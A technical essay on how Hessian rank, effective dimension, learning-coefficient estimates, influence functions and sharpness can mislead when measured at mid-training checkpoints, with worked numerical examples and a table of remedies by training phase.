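Hoogland and colleagues found their stages by estimating the learning coefficient at checkpoints throughout training. Other researchers read a checkpoint's sharpness as a sign of how well the network will generalize, or use its Hessian to work out which training examples shaped a prediction. All these diagnostics treat the shape of the loss around one setting of the weights as evidence about the network, which rests on four premises:

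1. The checkpoint is near a local minimum of the loss.
2. Its curvature reflects the network and not the optimizer.
3. The curvature of the loss tracks the function that the network computes.
4. The estimator is accurate.

A network in the middle of a long run can violate all four, and the phase of training affects which of them fails worst.

### Three ways to count directions

The simplest diagnostic is the Hessian rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) interpret it as an effective number of parameters, because a quadratic loss of rank r depends on only r combinations of the weights. A Hessian with eigenvalues 200, 10, 1 and 0.01 has rank 4, even though the loss barely changes along the eigenvector for 0.01.

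Effective dimension replaces this all-or-nothing count with a gradual one:

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues and z is a chosen cutoff. An eigenvalue far above z adds almost 1, one far below adds almost 0, and one equal to z adds a half. With z = 1, the four eigenvalues above contribute 0.995, 0.909, 0.5 and 0.010, for a total of 2.41. In Bayesian linear regression, z is the strength of the prior, and the sum counts the directions that the data determine.

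In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) measured the effective dimension of residual networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-100. Among networks wide enough to fit the data, the wider ones had lower effective dimension and test loss. The researchers recommend comparing only networks with low training loss and the same parameterization.

The learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as ε, the allowed loss above the minimum, approaches zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this volume is proportional to ε raised to the power of the coefficient. For the loss x² + y², the low-loss weights fill a disk of area πε, so the coefficient is 1. The coefficient does not rely on the Hessian. For the loss x²y⁴, it is ¼ even though every entry of the Hessian at the origin is zero.

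The rank still places bounds on it. At a minimum with d weights and Hessian rank r,

r/2 ≤ learning coefficient ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

Along a curved direction, the loss grows as the square of the distance, so the allowed distance shrinks as √ε and the direction contributes ½. Along a flat direction, the loss near a minimum grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance, so the direction contributes at most ¼. With two weights x and y, the loss x² + y⁴ reaches the upper bound of ¾, while the loss x² reaches the lower bound of ½ because changing y doesn't affect it.

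The bounds are tight only when few eigenvalues are zero. For a network with a million weights and a rank of 1,000, they allow a learning coefficient anywhere from 500 to 250,250. In special cases, symmetries can determine the coefficient exactly. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, finds points in polynomial networks where it is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group.

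### Checkpoints away from a minimum

A point with a negative Hessian eigenvalue cannot be a local minimum, because the loss is lower a short distance away. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout language-model pretraining, even after the learning rate had decayed. Negative eigenvalues make effective dimension hard to interpret. With z = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.9 contributes −9 and one of −2 contributes 2. One of −850 contributes almost exactly 1, which would normally indicate a direction firmly determined by the data, even though the loss curves downward along it.

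The Hessian's rank also depends on the distance from a minimum. Under squared error, the Hessian is the Gauss–Newton matrix plus a term proportional to the network's remaining errors. A linear network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and 10 outputs has 3,500 weights. For this network, the formulas of Singh and colleagues give a rank of 1,900 at a random initialization and, if the weight matrices keep full rank, 100 once the errors are zero. The network computes a 10 × 10 matrix throughout, but the rank matches that matrix's 100 entries only at the end, because most of the initial rank comes from the error term.

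Estimates of the learning coefficient depend even more on being at a minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it by letting the weights wander around the checkpoint w*:

w ← w − (s/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

Here n is the number of training examples, β is 1/log n, s is the step size and also the variance of the noise, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards the checkpoint. The gradient comes from a mini-batch. After discarding the early steps, they calculate

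estimate = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

On the parabola ½ax² without the pull, the noise spreads x until the extra loss averages 1/(2nβ), whatever the curvature a. Each curved direction therefore adds a half, as it should. With the pull, a short calculation shows that it adds

½ × a/(a + γ/(nβ))

For a quadratic loss, the estimate is half the effective dimension computed with a very small cutoff. With 50,000 examples and γ = 1, the cutoff is about 0.0002, and the estimate for the four-eigenvalue example is 1.99, close to the true value of 2.

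The formula assumes that the sampler won't find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint. If it does, the estimate is too low by nβ times the difference in loss. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600. In the worked example of an edge-of-stability cycle, an oscillation of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 200 adds 1 to the loss, so the estimate would be too low by about 4,600. A negative estimate is clearly wrong, since the true coefficient can never be negative. But if the true coefficient is 1,000, an excess loss of 0.1 gives an estimate of about 540, which looks reasonable.

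This error cannot exceed nβ times the training loss, because the loss cannot fall below zero. The error is therefore small in the terminal phase, but the bound is of little use for a language model, whose loss stays well above zero.

Chen and colleagues got negative estimates in their polygon experiments when the sampler dropped to a solution with lower loss. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer sampling. A stronger pull towards the checkpoint also helps, but Lau and colleagues warn that too strong a pull overwhelms the gradient and makes the estimate insensitive to the loss surface. *Estimating effective dimensionality of MNIST models*, a forum post on classifiers of handwritten digits, reports negative or very high values when the noise and the pull were poorly matched to how far a model had converged.

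Modular addition is a test with a partly known answer. In small networks that had learned to add numbers modulo a prime p, the estimates grew linearly with p, as theory predicts, and were within a factor of two of the predicted values. In networks of the same design that had to memorize a random table, the estimates grew roughly as p². Estimates for networks that had learned between four and seven separate ways of doing the addition were within about 10 per cent of each other, whereas one would expect a count of Hessian eigenvalues to rise with the number of methods or fall to zero.

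These results came from trained networks, and the estimates were noisier when the loss was further from zero. For checkpoints during training, the experimenters stopped the sampler from moving along the initial gradient, the direction in which the loss would fall fastest. The estimates then followed the validation loss through grokking. The sampler could still move in other downhill directions, so changes in the estimates over time are more trustworthy than their values.

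### Curvature that comes from the optimizer

At the edge of stability, full-batch gradient descent keeps the sharpness near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a difference in sharpness between two such runs mostly reflects their different learning rates. The runs can still differ in the trace of the Hessian, its smaller eigenvalues and the network's predictions.

Effective dimension is much less useful when training is unstable. In *SANE*, Wang and Roberts (2023) trained 225 classifiers on FashionMNIST at a wide range of learning rates. Over the course of a run, both sharpness and effective dimension correlated strongly with validation loss when training was stable, but less strongly at unstable learning rates. Across the final models, the correlation with validation loss was −0.18 for sharpness and −0.15 for effective dimension, so models with lower values tended to be slightly worse.

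During a loss spike, effective dimension rose almost to the number of eigenvalues that the researchers' Lanczos calculation could return, so it no longer measured anything about the network. In one run, the loss and effective dimension peaked at epoch 261, and the gradient norm peaked one epoch later. Measurements from a checkpoint saved during a spike therefore reflect when it was saved more than what the network had learned.

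The direction of the gradient can also mislead, because most of the gradient may lie along directions that contribute little to learning. Earlier work had found that SGD's gradients lie almost entirely in the space of the top few Hessian eigenvectors, usually one for each class. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested whether learning happens in that space by waiting until the gradient had aligned with those eigenvectors and then changing the update. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each step along the top eigenvectors, but training worked as well as before when they kept only the small remainder.

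A two-weight example shows how the gradient can point mostly along a sharp direction while progress depends on a flat one. With the loss ½(1000x² + y²), the gradient at x = 0.01 and y = 0.5 has components 10 and 0.5, so it points almost exactly along the sharp direction, x. Yet x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. Mini-batch noise keeps pushing x away from zero, and most of each gradient step undoes the last push, so progress depends on the slow movement of y.

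Song and colleagues confirmed the role of noise by switching to full-batch gradient descent partway through a run whose sharpness was below the threshold. The alignment disappeared almost immediately. Alignment also appeared in full-batch training at the edge of stability, where oscillation causes it instead of noise. There too, the aligned part of the step did not help lower the loss. The result also held for momentum and Adam.

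The top eigenvectors still matter for stability, because movement along them limits the sharpness. A diagnostic based on the top of the spectrum can therefore show how close a run is to instability, but it may miss most of what the network is learning.

### Curvature without a change in the function

Under cross-entropy, curvature shrinks as predictions become more confident, even if the predicted classes stay the same. Suppose this shrinks the example spectrum a thousandfold, to 0.2, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.00001. With z still at 1, the effective dimension falls from 2.41 to 0.18, and a rank estimate that counts only eigenvalues above 0.1 falls from 3 to 1, even though the true rank is still 4 and the network hasn't become simpler in any useful sense.

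A network that fits its data more confidently can have a lower effective dimension for that reason alone, which complicates Maddox and colleagues' comparison of networks of different widths. Requiring low training loss does not remove the problem, because two losses can both be close to zero and still differ by a factor of a thousand.

Multiplying a loss by a constant does not change its learning coefficient, but it can change the estimate, because the estimate uses a fixed cutoff. For the shrunken spectrum, the estimate falls from 1.99 to 1.42. This drop is spurious, though much smaller than the change in the effective dimension.

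Rescaling the weights can also change the curvature without changing the function, as in networks with normalization layers and in the two-weight network with output uv and target 1. At a perfect fit, the two-weight network has a sharpness of 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1. The learning coefficient is the same at both points because, as Cullen and colleagues note, smooth, invertible changes of variables do not change it.

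But the coefficient does depend on how a model represents functions. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that outputs

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1, the error grows in proportion to the distance from 1, so the squared loss is a parabola and the coefficient is ½. Near w = 0, the error is proportional to w⁸ and the loss to w¹⁶, which gives a coefficient of 1/16. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler of the two. Lau and colleagues doubt that real networks behave in such a contrived way, but the example shows that a low coefficient does not by itself mean that a network has found a simple rule.

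### Errors in the measurement

The Hessian of a mini-batch tends to have a larger top eigenvalue and a more negative bottom one than the Hessian of the full loss. Suppose there are two weights and two equally likely batches. One batch has curvature 3 along the first weight and −1 along the second, and the other batch has the reverse. The full loss has curvature 1 in both directions, so it has no negative curvature, but each batch has a top eigenvalue of 3 and a bottom one of −1. Averaging these eigenvalues over more batches would not help, because they are the same for every batch. The trace does not have this problem, since it is 2 for each batch and for the full loss.

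*Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) models a mini-batch Hessian as the full Hessian plus a random matrix that shrinks as the batch grows. In the simplest such model, the eigenvalues of the random matrix spread from −2q to 2q, where q is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size. An isolated eigenvalue λ of the full Hessian appears in the mini-batch Hessian as λ + q²/λ if λ is above q. With q = 10, an eigenvalue of 20 appears as 25, and quadrupling the batch size lowers this to 21.25. An eigenvalue below q can't be distinguished from those of the random matrix, so with q = 10 a network whose true sharpness is 5 would appear to have a sharpness of 20.

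A more accurate method is to multiply the same vector by the Hessians of many batches and average the results before computing eigenvalues, which amounts to using a larger batch. But averaging would be a mistake when studying the stability of SGD, because it removes the variation between batches, which is part of what needs to be measured.

ReLU activations also make curvature hard to measure, because they create kinks in the loss where the second derivative doesn't exist. According to *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026), the value that automatic differentiation returns at a kink is a convention and may not belong to any true Hessian. Automatic differentiation can also miss the curvature that many kinks produce together. For example, if we average |x − c| over many values of c spread evenly between −1 and 1, the result for x in that range is almost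 exactly the parabola (x² + 1)/2, which has curvature 1. But automatic differentiation would return 0 almost everywhere, because each piece of the average is straight.

Sampling introduces its own errors. Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on deep linear networks, where theory gives the learning coefficient. It was accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights but needed separate tuning for each size. The estimate was too low when the steps were too small for the sampler to reach its final spread, and steps that were too large made the estimate too high or caused the calculation to fail. They recommend a step size for which a standard test would accept 90 to 95 per cent of the moves. Their instructions for reaching this range are reversed. A low acceptance rate is a sign of numerical error and calls for smaller steps, not larger ones.

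For most networks, no one knows the true learning coefficient. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a sampler has converged. Lau and colleagues therefore compare estimates between similar models. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Those settings also leave the weights further from a minimum, which by itself lowers the estimate. The training loss was close to zero in most runs, so this bias was probably small.

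The size of the bias depends on nβ. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) set nβ to 30 for small transformers and ran eight chains of 4,000 steps for each estimate, discarding the first 2,500. At that setting, an excess loss of 0.001 shifts the estimate by only 0.03. But the sampler also reaches weights with a higher loss, so the estimate describes a wider neighborhood of the checkpoint than the theoretical definition does.

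### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example were missing. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all n examples sum to zero. Removing an example with gradient g therefore moves the minimum by approximately H⁻¹g/n, where H is the Hessian. The estimated effect on a test example's loss is the dot product of this shift and the test example's gradient.

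The smallest eigenvalues affect the predicted shift most because the formula uses the inverse. If g has a component of 1 along every eigenvector, the shift is 0.005/n along a direction with eigenvalue 200 and 100/n along one with eigenvalue 0.01. An error of 0.02 in the small eigenvalue could make it −0.01 and reverse the predicted shift along that direction. An eigenvalue of zero makes the formula undefined. The checkpoint therefore has to be at a strict local minimum, where every small move raises the loss, although *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) stresses that the loss does not have to be convex.

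In practice, researchers replace the Hessian H with the Gauss–Newton matrix plus a damping constant c on the diagonal. The Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues under squared error or cross-entropy, so the damped matrix always has an inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that, at an unconverged checkpoint, the influence estimate then approximates the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of retraining without the example. This response is the change in the network if training continued from the checkpoint with less weight on that example, and with penalties for changing the network's other predictions or its weights.

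This second question can be answered at any checkpoint, even during an oscillation. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, describes the argument that influence functions seemed fragile in earlier tests because those tests compared them with retraining, and that they are accurate when compared with the proximal response. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but someone who wants to know what a model would have been like without certain data needs to know what retraining would produce. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies of language models have found only a weak relationship between influence scores and the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

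The phase of training also affects the scores. Once confident predictions have shrunk the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix well below c, the inverse is roughly 1/c in every direction, and the score is roughly proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. The gradients shrink as well, so the examples the network has learned best get scores close to zero, even if they were decisive earlier in training. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inverse by sampling weights around the checkpoint, but this requires a well-tuned sampler.

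### Sharpness as a predictor of generalization

The idea that flat minima generalize better dates from the 1990s. The intuition is that if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, the weights can be specified less precisely and so contain less information about the training set. The two-weight example illustrates the standard objection, since rescaling raises the sharpness fiftyfold without changing any prediction.

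One reply is to measure curvature relative to the size of each weight. Multiplying row i and column i of the Hessian by |wᵢ| gives the two-weight network a top eigenvalue of 2 at every perfect fit, whatever the relative sizes of the weights. But *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) cites evidence that sharpness may not correlate strongly with generalization in modern architectures, and a proof that some of the flattest models do not generalize. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) concludes that flatness is not good in itself, and that sharpness should be judged in light of the complexity of the function the network has learned.

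Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested sharpness and complexity together. For each architecture, they trained many networks with different settings and kept those with a low training loss. They then took every pair in which one network was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss. A rate near 50 per cent would mean the measures predict the gap no better than chance.

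All the sharpness measures were relative to the size of the weights. One used the trace of the rescaled Hessian, and the other used the average rise in loss when each weight changed at random by about half its size. The complexity measure was either the norm of the weights or the function norm, the overall size of the network's logits on a fixed set of examples. The table gives the percentage of contradictions in networks without batch normalization.

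| Network | Complexity measure | Hessian trace | Large random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | weight norm | 49.5 | 3.4 |
| ResNet18 | function norm | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 | weight norm | 61.0 | 3.0 |
| VGG13 | function norm | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| WideResNet | weight norm | 51.0 | 40.0 |
| WideResNet | function norm | 27.7 | 31.3 |

In ResNet18 and VGG13, the Hessian trace combined with the weight norm did not predict the generalization gap, but the effect of large random changes to the weights predicted it well. Cheng and colleagues found that the size of the change mattered much more than whether they used the trace or the top eigenvalue. This supports a link between generalization and robustness to noise in the weights, but weakens the case for using the Hessian to predict generalization, because the Hessian describes only infinitesimal changes.

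The function norm did well even with the Hessian trace, and also when networks with different architectures were pooled. Part of this success may come from how test loss is calculated. Each confident mistake adds a lot to the test loss of a network with large logits, so its gap in loss tends to be larger even if it makes no more mistakes. Repeating the analysis with the gap in accuracy would show how much of the relationship remains. The method also leaves out pairs in which the flatter network is the more complex one, and none of the measures explains WideResNet without batch normalization.

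Cheng and colleagues kept only well-trained networks, so their results do not show that sharpness predicts anything in the middle of a run. They also distinguish between a quantity that predicts generalization and one that is useful to penalize during training. Methods that steer training toward flat regions can improve test accuracy even if sharpness is a poor way to rank finished networks.

### Remedies

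The right remedy depends on what distorts the measurement, which changes over a run.

| Phase | Main distortion | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable sharpening | mini-batch noise, scale of the weights | more data per measurement, scale-free measures |
| Edge of stability | displacement by oscillation, sharpness tied to η | averaging weights, a brief cut in η |
| Loss spike | readings change from step to step | frequent checkpoints before and after |
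| Terminal phase with cross-entropy | curvature shrinks with confidence, rounding | a relative cutoff, 64-bit arithmetic |
| Language-model pretraining | negative curvature, high remaining loss | both ends of the spectrum, comparisons over time |

Averaging the weights over successive steps removes most of an oscillation. If the displacement along a direction with curvature 200 is 0.100 at one step and −0.103 at the next, the midpoint is 0.0015 from the center, and the extra loss drops from about 1 to 0.0002. The learning-coefficient sampler then starts much closer to a minimum. The measured sharpness still depends on the optimizer, because sharpness on the central flow also stays at 2/η. Averaging across a spike can fail, since the weights before and after may lie in different valleys separated by higher loss. A simple check is whether the averaged weights have a lower loss than the checkpoints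 used to compute them.

Lowering the learning rate before measuring has a similar effect, but it also allows the sharpness to rise. In the worked cycle, with η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 200, reducing η to 0.003 multiplies the oscillation by 0.4 at each step. Ten steps shrink it about 10,000-fold, while progressive sharpening adds only about 0.3 to the sharpness. After thousands of steps the sharpness could be far higher, because the stability limit is now 667. A brief reduction on a copy of the run therefore gives a cleaner picture of the original network, but a long one changes the network being measured. With mini-batches the reduction has to last longer, because noise along flatter directions fades slowly. At a curvature of 1, a displacement takes about 230 steps to halve.

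The choice of curvature measure should also depend on the question. The preconditioned Hessian is the right measure for Adam's stability, but it describes the network poorly because it changes with Adam's divisors even when the weights stay the same. Critical sharpness takes little enough compute to use on very large models, but it also depends on the optimizer because it measures curvature along the next update.

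A scale-free measure is better for comparing networks. Wang and Roberts set the cutoff z to a fixed multiple of the second-largest eigenvalue. With a multiple of 0.1, the example spectrum has an effective dimension of 2.41 both before and after it shrinks a thousandfold. In their experiments, this measure stayed correlated with validation loss during training runs, even at very large learning rates. Across the 225 final models, the correlation was 0.42, better than the alternatives but modest. The measure also stayed steady while validation loss rose from overfitting, so it can't replace a held-out test set.

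Higher precision corrects a narrower error, softmax collapse, which makes the computed value of p(1 − p) exactly zero. Calculating the loss and its derivatives in 64 bits can restore the true value, but that value is so small that a fixed cutoff would still ignore it. Higher precision is therefore useful here mainly with a relative cutoff.

Repeating a measurement with new random seeds for the mini-batches shows how much the result depends on the data sampled. New seeds for the sampler show its random error, and new seeds for training show whether a pattern belongs to the task or to one network. None of these detects a bias that every repetition shares. For example, ten sampler runs started from the same oscillating checkpoint can give estimates that agree closely and are all too low. A better check is to run the whole procedure on a model of similar size for which the correct value is known,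 as Lau and colleagues did with deep linear networks, and to start it from checkpoints deliberately away from the minimum.
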